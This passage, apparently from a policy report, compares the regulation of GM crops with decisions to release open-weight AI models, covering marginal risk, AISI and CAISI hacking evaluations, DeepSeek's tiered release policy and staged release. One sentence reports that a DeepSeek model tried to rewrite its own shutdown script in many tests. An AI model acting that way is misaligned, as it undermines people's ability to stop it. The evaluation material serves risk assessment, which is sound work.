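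The record fits this theory quite well. The National Academies found that resistance evolved slowly where farmers combined high doses with refuges, and appeared where they did not. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is the clearest example. In India, where farmers rarely planted refuges, resistance to two Bt proteins is widespread. In the United States, farmers planted refuges for the first ten years, and a later campaign combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths. The government declared the pest eradicated from American cotton in 2018.

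Bruce Tabashnik, Jeffrey Fabrick and Yves Carrière counted 26 cases worldwide in which pest resistance had made a Bt crop less effective by 2020, up from three in 2005. Each case is one pest's response to one Bt protein in one country. In 30 other cases, they found no loss of susceptibility.

Foreseeing a problem did not guarantee a good rule. Bt maize aimed at the corn rootworm did not produce a high dose of the toxin, and in 2002 most of EPA's scientific advisers on the question wanted refuges to cover half the crop. EPA required 20%. Farmers in Iowa began to see resistant rootworms in 2009.

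### Weeds that resist glyphosate

Herbicide-resistant weeds have probably caused more trouble than resistant insects, and regulators did much less to prevent them. When farmers spray the same weedkiller every year, the few weeds that survive leave most of the seed. Scientists at Monsanto, which sold both the herbicide glyphosate and the seed for crops that tolerate it, argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance in the field, partly because glyphosate-tolerant crops had been so hard to engineer. Australian researchers had found a resistant ryegrass the year before, on land where nobody had grown a GM crop. Researchers have since reported glyphosate resistance in about 60 weed species worldwide.

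The EPA had rules to conserve insects' susceptibility to Bt, but for many years had no comparable rule for glyphosate. USDA asked whether the glyphosate-tolerant crop was a plant pest, which it was not. So an agency took responsibility for resistant insects but none did for resistant weeds, which was the main difference between the two cases. A refuge would not have worked for weeds, but farmers can delay resistance by rotating crops and combining different ways of killing weeds.

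Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate additional herbicides, including dicamba, which can drift onto neighbouring fields. American farmers could first legally spray dicamba over tolerant soybeans in 2017. By October of that year, it had damaged about 1.5 million hectares of other soybeans, according to a survey by Kevin Bradley of the University of Missouri.

The effect of herbicide-tolerant crops on farmers' total herbicide use depends on the crop and the measure. Edward Perry and colleagues found that American growers of tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide by weight than other soybean growers between 1998 and 2011, but about the same amount after adjusting for toxicity. The National Academies consider total weight uninformative, since a kilogram of one herbicide can be far more harmful than a kilogram of another.

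### StarLink maize and escaped genes

StarLink was a Bt maize made by Aventis. Its Bt protein, Cry9C, broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, a warning sign that it might cause allergies. In 1998 EPA therefore approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. In September 2000, campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in supermarket taco shells. Food companies recalled more than 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a percent of US maize land.

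Government scientists tested blood from 28 people who thought StarLink had made them ill and found that none had antibodies to Cry9C. EPA's advisers thought the test might have missed some allergies. The economic damage is better established. Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that the episode lowered American maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year.

The assessors had identified the hazard and been suitably cautious about it. They misjudged exposure because they assumed that farmers and grain merchants would keep two identical-looking kinds of maize apart. EPA then stopped granting approvals that covered only animal feed.

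Assessors also foresaw that genes would escape. In 2010 Meredith Schafer and colleagues surveyed North Dakota roadsides at regular intervals and found oilseed rape growing wild at 288 of 634 sites. Most of the plants they tested carried a gene for herbicide tolerance, and two carried genes for tolerance to two herbicides, a combination that no company had sold. In Quebec, Suzanne Warwick and colleagues studied wild turnips that had crossed with GM oilseed rape. Hybrids fell from 85 of about 200 plants in 2002 to 5 of 200 in 2005, but the gene persisted in the population for at least six years, mostly without herbicide spraying to favour it.

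So far these escapes have mainly cost money, through lost sales and extra weed control. The National Academies found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but added that long-term changes are hard to attribute. For example, researchers still disagreed in 2016 about whether glyphosate had contributed to the monarch butterfly's decline by killing milkweed, although pollen had turned out to be only a small problem for the butterfly. The committee also could not determine whether GM crops had encouraged American farmers to grow fewer kinds of crop, because nobody had tested for a causal link.

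Resistant insects, resistant weeds, mixed grain and escaped genes were all harms that somebody had named in advance, so they were problems of uncertainty rather than ignorance. This is some evidence that experts can anticipate the main dangers of a GM crop, but it is weaker than it looks because people are more likely to find harms they are already looking for.

### What approval costs

In a 2022 study for the trade association CropLife International, the consultancy AgbioInvestor put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $115 million, including about $43 million for regulatory work. The process took 16.5 years on average. A large company can recover that money from maize or soybean sales, but a university that develops a disease-resistant cassava probably cannot. This may help explain why two traits in a few big crops still dominate the market, though the National Academies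 also cite scientific, economic and social reasons.

Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler found that approvals took an average of 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015, less than the average of 2,467 days in the United States between 1998 and 2015. But the American figure includes years of field trials, whereas most of the European approvals were for imports, which need no trials in Europe. The comparison is very different for a crop that farmers want to grow, as the history of maize 1507 shows.

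Delaying a crop can cause deaths if the crop is valuable enough. Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that postponing an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria by one year would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to 100 to 3,000 deaths. The wide range for deaths shows how uncertain such calculations are.

### Golden Rice

The most famous case of harmful delay is Golden Rice, which Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues first described in 2000. They engineered it to make beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A, because a severe lack of the vitamin can blind or kill children.

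In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India, a measure that also counts years lived with disabilities such as blindness. They inferred from the delay that, if the government was weighing benefits against costs and allowing for the value of waiting, it must have acted as if approval carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year. They interpret this figure as a measure of the opposition's economic power, but it could also include genuine worries about the environment, because their method gives only the size of the perceived cost, not its source.

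The estimated health loss of about 140,000 life years a year is reasonable for a rice that works. An earlier study by Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim put the potential benefit for India at between 204,000 and 1.4 million. The assumption that the rice was ready in the early 2000s is more doubtful. The original plants contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then chose a line that yielded poorly in field trials, apparently because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes, and had to switch to another.

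The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover therefore argue that technical problems explain much of the delay. They add that vitamin A deficiency among young children in the Philippines fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice. Supporters reply that regulation slowed the technical work too, since strict rules make it expensive to try many lines in the field, and that activists destroyed a Philippine trial in 2013. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody has convincingly shown how much of the delay each accounts for. A fair estimate of the harm from caution would count only the delay after a usable rice existed, so it would be smaller but not zero.

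The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first country to approve it for cultivation. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace went to court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt aubergine, and ordered the government to stop commercial growing until it had proof of safety and legal compliance. PhilRice, the government institute that had developed the local varieties, asked the court to reconsider.

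The precautionary principle is unusually powerful in the Philippines because court rules tell judges to apply it when science cannot fully establish a causal link between an activity and environmental harm. The Supreme Court used it in 2015 to stop field trials of the aubergine, then set its decision aside in 2016 because the trials were already over. The 2024 order comes close to a ban that lasts until safety is shown. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found Golden Rice safe to eat, but the court that issued the order was also concerned about the environment and about how the government would monitor the crop. If it gave no weight to children who might go without vitamin A, it considered the risks of allowing the crop but not those of blocking it, as Sunstein's critique would predict.

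### Is Europe more precautionary than America?

James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues found no significant difference, on average, in how strictly Europe and the United States regulated risks from 1970 to 2004, although GM crops give the impression that only Europe is cautious. They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, picked 100 at random, and compared how strictly each side had regulated them in every year of that period. Europe had become modestly stricter relative to the United States since about 1990, but for most risks the relative position had not changed.

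The strength of this 2005 study is its random sample, because earlier comparisons had relied on famous disputes. Europe was stricter about GM food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about risks such as fine particles in the air and the possible spread of mad cow disease through donated blood. The study is limited because it gives equal weight to strict rules for trivial and major risks, and its data end in 2004. Still, its findings make it hard to attribute Europe's policy on GM crops to a general preference for precaution. Something particular to food, farming or the mad cow crisis is a better explanation.

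### The 2026 regulation on gene-edited plants

Since the 2010s, plant breeders have been able to make small changes at chosen places in a plant's DNA, most often with a tool called CRISPR. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such newer techniques fell under the GM rules and did not qualify for the exemption given to older ways of causing mutations. The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the law no longer suited these plants, and it proposed a new one in 2023. Parliament approved the final text without amendment on 17 June 2026. The new law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028.

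The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), covers plants that breeders make by editing existing DNA or by adding DNA from species that could be crossed with the plant. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones, and to qualify they have to meet these conditions:

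- Each edit replaces or inserts no more than 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or deletes any number of them, with at most three such edits in each protein-coding sequence.
- Longer stretches of DNA may be added or swapped in if they already exist in the breeders' gene pool, and the plant's own DNA may be flipped or moved. These changes must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that pool.
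- The total number of changes is no more than 20 for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have three times as many as a plant with two.
- The breeder did not intend the plant to tolerate a herbicide or make a known insecticide.

All other plants that the law covers are in category 2. The examples below show how differently the rules can treat similar plants.

| Plant | Rules from July 2028 |
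|---|---|
| Tomato with a short deletion in each of two genes | Category 1 |
| Potato with an intact disease-resistance gene from a wild potato, inserted without interrupting another gene | Category 1 |
| Oilseed rape with one edited nucleotide that makes it tolerate a herbicide | Category 2 |
| Oilseed rape with the same tolerance from a chemically induced mutation | Exempt from GM rules, as before |
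| Maize with a Bt gene from a bacterium | Older GM rules, unchanged |

For a category 1 plant, authorities check only that it meets the conditions and do not carry out a GM risk assessment. Ordinary food law still applies, including a safety assessment if the food's composition has changed significantly. Seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the plants, but the food needs no GM label. Organic farmers cannot use category 1 plants. Category 2 plants still need authorisation, labelling and tracing, and national governments can still ban their cultivation. However, assessors can adapt their data requirements to the plant, and authorities can waive environmental monitoring in justified cases.

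### Objections to the new rules

Scientists disagree about the limit of 20 changes. ANSES, the French food and environmental safety agency, warned in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023) that edits can alter how a plant functions and that the proposed criteria did not account for the resulting risks. Mullins, Bresson and colleagues replied for EFSA in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (2024) that an ordinary maize plant acquires 20 to 30 new mutations each generation, and that chemicals or radiation can cause thousands of times as many. They called the limit conservative but acknowledged that the exact number was a policy choice and that the criteria do not measure risk.

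*The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* objects that the location of a change matters at least as much as its size, and that editing can produce combinations that conventional breeders struggle to reach. This is a good argument against using the number of edits to measure danger, but a weaker one for reviewing every edited plant, because location also matters for random mutations, which Europe does not review. Still, equivalence to a conventional plant does not guarantee safety. In the 1960s American breeders produced the Lenape potato by ordinary crossing, and had to withdraw it after it turned out to contain too much of a natural poison.

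The exemption could cover most new plants. *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?* examined 148 plants in development. It could classify 85 of them under the proposed law, and 80 of those (94%) would be in category 1. The share should be somewhat lower under the final law, because Parliament insisted on excluding plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides.

Other opponents are more concerned about choice and ownership than about toxicity. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), the Austrian GM-free food industry group ARGE Gentechnik-frei complains that the law drops labelling and tracing for most edited products and leaves liability unresolved. Seed savers fear that companies will patent more plants. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that both Slovakia and a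 group led by German organic breeders had challenged the law in the EU courts by September 2026. GMWatch's *Review 606* adds that in June the High Court in London ruled against the British government's removal of mandatory labelling and tracing for gene-edited products.

The loss of tracing also makes safety problems harder to detect. If an edited tomato caused a rare allergy, doctors would find it harder to connect the cases because nothing on the food would identify the variety. The public database and seed labels would help investigators only after someone had begun to suspect the tomato.

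### A correction, but a slow one

Supporters can fairly cite the new law as an example of precaution working as intended. Regulators restricted a technique when it was new, scientists studied it, and the EU loosened the rules when the evidence was reassuring. The law also requires the Commission to evaluate the results, though possibly not until ten years after the first decision under it.

But the correction will have taken ten years from the 2018 ruling to the day the rules apply, and seven from the Commission's own conclusion that the old law was unsuitable. It is also incomplete, because the law offers no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. The law also leaves the rules unchanged for crops with genes from unrelated species, on the grounds that the added gene might bring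 specific risks and that nothing indicates a need to adapt the current rules. The GM crops with thirty years of field evidence therefore keep the strictest rules, while newer techniques with a shorter record get the exemption. The EU's justification, that the new plants are similar to conventional ones, is reasonable, but it means that the long record of older GM crops had little influence on how Europe regulates them.

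The exclusion of herbicide tolerance reflects that record. The law's preamble says that careless use of such crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Even so, the older exemption for induced mutations remains.

Nobody has reliably measured how much Europe lost because of the delay. Ludlow and colleagues blame precaution for a fall in the EU's share of global agricultural research spending, from a third in 1995 to under 8% in 2014, but the web page they cite is about research on chemical pesticides, so it is poor evidence about GM crops. European farmers have had fewer varieties to choose from, and some European plant scientists have had to run their trials abroad, but nobody knows what the crops that were never developed would have been worth.

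### What a good outcome can and cannot prove

GM food has done no detectable harm to health, but Europe's early caution may still have been reasonable. In the release table, waiting a year for a perfect test was clearly the best choice when the chance of harm was 8%, even though the test would find the product harmless in 92 of 100 such cases and the regulator would seem to have wasted a year. We have to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. By that standard, a pause in the mid-1990s is easier to defend than continued refusals twenty years later, when much more evidence was available.

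The safety record also covers only crops that passed some kind of screening. Pioneer dropped its soybean with the Brazil nut gene after a test, so the record doesn't include it. Nobody can tell from the crops on the market how many harmful ones would have been sold without testing. The record also covers mostly two traits, so it provides little evidence about plants that make a drug or survive drought.

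Comparing Europe with America is not a controlled experiment either, because European farmers grew few GM crops but fed their animals large amounts of imported GM soybeans. European regulators also learned a great deal from fields in North and South America without taking the risk themselves. Long-term evidence from farms existed only because some countries planted GM crops without waiting for it.

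## Comparing an open AI model with what is already available

The first countries to plant GM crops produced evidence that other regulators could use. Early open-weight models also provide evidence for decisions about later ones, but they change those decisions too, because by the time a developer wants to publish a new model, people can usually download several slightly weaker ones and pay to use stronger closed ones. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools, such as search engines.

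A regulator would calculate the marginal risk of releasing a model by subtracting the harm expected without the release from the harm expected with it. Suppose fraudsters would steal £100 million next year using existing models, and £103 million if they could also use the new one. The marginal risk is £3 million, even if every fraudster switches to the new model.

Substitutes reduce the benefits of a release as well as its harms. They are not included in the release table, so a ban is worth 0 there. At the more worried expert's 20% chance of harm, release is worth −12. If attackers could do 70% of the damage with other models anyway, the loss caused by the release falls to 30, and release is worth 2. But if legitimate users could also get 70% of the benefit from other models, the gain falls to 3, and release is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 30 = −3.6. A regulator who allows for substitutes only on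 the harm side will approve too many releases. Commey's model avoids this mistake by using separate rates of finding a substitute for attackers and defenders.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for these assessments in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). ("Foundation model" is a common term for a general-purpose AI model.) The method covers one kind of misuse at a time.

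1. **Threat identification.** Assessors specify who might misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. **Existing risk.** They estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** They look at what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** They ask what an open model adds, given the answers so far.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** They consider whether defences could adapt, and how quickly.
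6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** They state what they have taken for granted and what could change the result.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases and got different answers. The marginal risk seemed low for attackers using a model to find flaws in software, because they already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. The marginal risk was considerable for people making fake sexual images of someone without consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but open image generators made it much faster and easier, and the victims had few defences. Without the second result, critics could suspect that the method always favours release.

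They also found that earlier studies of misuse often left out steps. For example, it is easy to show that a model can write a convincing phishing email, but harder to find out whether the email would get past existing filters or whether fraudsters already had enough convincing emails.

### The American decision to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report used the same idea, considering what open weights add to the risks and benefits of closed models and other existing technologies. NTIA judged that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future.

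It therefore recommended monitoring. The government would collect evidence about what open models can do and how people misuse them, evaluate it, and restrict access to some weights or take other measures if the risks became serious enough. This is roughly the reverse of a provisional ban under trade law, because the permission is provisional and the government has to keep looking for reasons to end it. But if monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, officials can restrict only later models.

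Both documents are now out of date. NTIA published its report a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, then a leading open-weight model, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The low estimate of marginal risk for hacking also predates open models that can carry out much of a network attack by themselves. This is not a flaw in Kapoor and colleagues' method, whose sixth step is to state what could change the result, but nobody should cite the 2024 findings as evidence about current models.

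### Choosing the comparator

Substantial equivalence is a similar method, since assessors compare a GM food with a conventional one that people already accept. In both methods the result depends on the comparator. EFSA and ACRE disagreed about maize 1507 partly because ACRE compared the maize with the insecticides that farmers would otherwise spray.

Comparison with conventional maize is more reassuring than comparison with an existing AI model, because conventional maize has a long history of safe use. An existing model may have been available for only a few months and may never have been found safe. A new model with no marginal risk could therefore be as dangerous as the existing one.

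The comparator in GM assessment also changes little, because European assessors compare each new GM crop with a non-GM plant, however many GM crops they have already approved. An open-weight model, by contrast, becomes part of the comparator for the next model as soon as its developer publishes it.

Assessors of an open model can choose between at least three comparators. Almost any recent model adds something to what a person can do with a search engine alone. A new model adds less beyond what the strongest existing open-weight model offers, and perhaps nothing beyond what the strongest closed model offers. But the closed model is a fair comparator only if attackers can use it for the same purpose, which its safeguards are meant to prevent.

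### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters for marginal risk because it indicates roughly how soon abilities that only closed models now have will be available without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI published its first measurement of this gap for hacking. It tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

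The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a badly designed code. Typically, a technical person with little security experience could solve 18 of them, and eight would need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network, starting after the attacker has got in. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs.

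| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None given (did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse in the network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

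The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Price is part of marginal risk because an attacker can make up for a weak model with more attempts. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. But real runs are not independent, and repetition helps little if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

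AISI states several limits. It did not try to maximise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it treats them as weaker evidence, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI ran the open models through other companies' services, so real costs may differ from the advertised ones. The tests did not cover biology or any other field outside hacking.

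Open models may be fewer months behind closed models than before but further behind in ability, so a gap in months can also mislead. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from February, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

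### The evaluation of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the scores. Besides the network simulation, the institutes used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks.

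| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

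In these results, Kimi K3's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. It adds nothing to what is possible with the leading closed models, but it takes the average attack six steps further than GLM-5.2 does. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas the public gets those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably the fairer comparator for a criminal without special access, while the closed models may be fairer for a state that can build or steal a strong model.

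The Decoder suggests that safeguards on closed models may also have limited Kimi K3's hacking ability. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking, which would explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on hacking. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also delay the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones, but the explanation depends on a disputed accusation.

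### Small increments that add up

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that each release in a series can add an acceptably small amount of risk while the total becomes large. Bengio and colleagues make this objection in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises expected yearly damage by no more than 10% over what existing models make possible. Expected yearly damage starts at 100, and each new model raises it by exactly 10%.

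| Releases so far | Expected yearly damage | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 16 | 459 | 10% | 359% |
| 24 | 985 | 10% | 885% |

The regulator has followed its rule every time and allowed the damage to grow almost tenfold. It would have refused a single model that caused the whole increase. Stefánsson found a similar problem with regulators who ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe.

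One reply is Commey's point that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor is about to publish an equivalent one. This is a good reply for a single developer if the prediction about the competitor is correct, but it works less well for developers as a group. Two companies with equally capable models could each argue that their release adds nothing because the other is about to publish, and both models would be released even if neither company would have published alone.

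A second reply is that defences improve too. If each release raises the damage by 10% and defenders then cut it by 10%, each round multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after 24 releases it has fallen from 100 to about 79. Kapoor and colleagues' third and fifth steps cover existing and future defences, so a full assessment would include this effect. Whether defenders can keep up is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the type of harm. Software companies can patch a flaw in days, but people who appear in fake sexual images have no comparable fix.

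Supporters of open release can also point out that the benefits accumulate. If each model in the table also added to the value of medical research or cheap software, a tenfold rise in damage might still be worth accepting. This is a reason for regulators to compare total benefits with total harms, rather than looking only at what the latest model adds.

The most practical answer is to use a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. If the regulator in the example also refused to let damage rise more than 50% above the starting level, it would stop approving releases after the fourth, because the fifth would take the damage to 161. This limit is somewhat unfair to the fifth developer, whose model increases the damage by no larger a percentage than the earlier models did. It also fails if developers elsewhere ignore it. But the regulator would at least have to decide openly that a large total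 was acceptable before allowing it.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek tried to combine relative and absolute limits in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still intends to follow this version. Even so, the policy is a rare example of a leading open-weight developer writing down when it would keep a model closed.

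In the policy, DeepSeek says that it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. It assesses publication of the weights separately from access through its own website and programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for one does not carry over to the other. The assessment covers four areas:

- **Cyberattacks**, particularly on a large scale.
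- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people or a few very influential ones.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They test every model intended for open release with the filters on DeepSeek's own service turned off, since those filters do not come with the weights. In November, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

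DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek does this separately for each area, with no overall ranking. A model that is ordinary in most respects could therefore still face the strictest conditions because of its skill in biology. The conditions in the table come mainly from Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

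| Tier | The model's ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, applies safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), tests without service filters and considers a staged release, and its ethics committee approves |
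| L3 | Equal to or above frontier models | A red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee approves |

"Frontier models" here means the world's leading models available only through a controlled service. A red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level that DeepSeek would not accept. The red lines follow a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which, according to Guancha, defines them by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

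### Relative and absolute limits in the policy

The L1 tier is based on marginal risk. DeepSeek can publish an L1 model after an ordinary assessment because people can already download a stronger one. Suppose DeepSeek judged hacking ability only by the network simulation and had a model that completed 14 steps on average. Before Kimi K3 came out, the model would have been in L2, because the strongest open-weight model in that test, GLM-5.2, completed 11 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17, so after its release the same model would be in L1 and would no longer need a red-line analysis.

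This is correct by the logic of marginal risk, since an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead. But it also lets a less careful competitor loosen DeepSeek's conditions by publishing first. If that competitor's model were already beyond a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without the analysis that would reveal the problem. DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. That general rule might catch such a case, but L1 assessors would have less reason to look for it.

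L3 adds an absolute limit. DeepSeek has to show that the remaining risk is below the red line by a clear margin, even if the model is no more dangerous than a closed model already on sale. This makes sense because the closed model still has its filters and monitoring. The burden of proof is also on the people inside DeepSeek who want to publish, since the weights stay private if the analysis is inconclusive.

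At L2, a comparison with other models determines whether a red-line analysis is necessary, and that analysis then assesses the risk itself. Based on the institutes' tests, Kimi K3 would have been an L2 model for hacking, stronger than GLM-5.2 and weaker than the American closed models.

The policy also responds to the accumulation objection. Cheng reports that every risk estimate must record how severe and how likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is and why, what the model adds at the margin, and what it contributes cumulatively. This is close to keeping a fixed baseline next to the moving one. However, recording a cumulative contribution is weaker than limiting it, and the published accounts mention no numerical limit on the total.

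ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also has to choose the tests and comparison models, and that choice could determine which side of a boundary a borderline model falls on. Suppose the red line for some kind of attack were a 1% chance a year, and DeepSeek's experts estimated the model's risk at 0.6%, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 2%. The best estimate would be below the line, but the top of the range would be well above it. Without a rule about which figure to use, two careful committees could reach opposite decisions.

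DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its test results and the reasons for each release, but ChinaTechNews found no commitment to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders can test the weights only after they are public, which is too late to affect the decision. Before release, the main check is an ethics committee with at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company also requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases, and the committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need. But most or all of the people who decide whether a margin is large enough will work for the company that wants to release the model.

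## Testing and staging a release that cannot be recalled

Under DeepSeek's policy, the company should consider a staged release for models in its middle tier. Crop regulators have long required one. Under the EU's step-by-step rule, a GM crop moves from the greenhouse to field trials and then to the market, and each move depends on the results so far. An AI developer can follow a similar sequence.

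| Crop | AI model | What the developer can learn | How to reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Use inside the company | What the model can do, and its obvious faults | Change or delete the model |
| Small field trials | Access for selected outside users | What specialists find when they test or attack it | End their access |
| Larger field trials | Hosted access for the public | How people use and misuse it with the safeguards on | Add safeguards, ban users or close the service |
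| Market | Published weights | How people use original and altered copies, if anyone notices | None |

A crop that reaches the market is the same plant that was tested in trials, so the trial results are evidence, though imperfect, of how it will behave when grown in more fields. Publishing a model's weights changes the product as well as the exposure, because the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply and users can retrain the model.

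Developers have few ways to stage the final release of a model's weights. They can limit downloads to approved users, but a single leak makes the weights public. When Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week. The LL601 rice also escaped from its trials, but growers could test their seed and stop planting the contaminated variety.

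### Staged release in practice

The standard example of staged release is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it for spam and disinformation, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

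OpenAI used the interval to learn from outside researchers, who studied how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that its detection software recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. But two graduate students had published their own model of the same size in August, so by then OpenAI was withholding very little.

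OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of a larger model each time. The smaller versions were a better field trial than hosted access would have been, because researchers could observe what people did once they had the weights. The method's weakness is that a larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lack.

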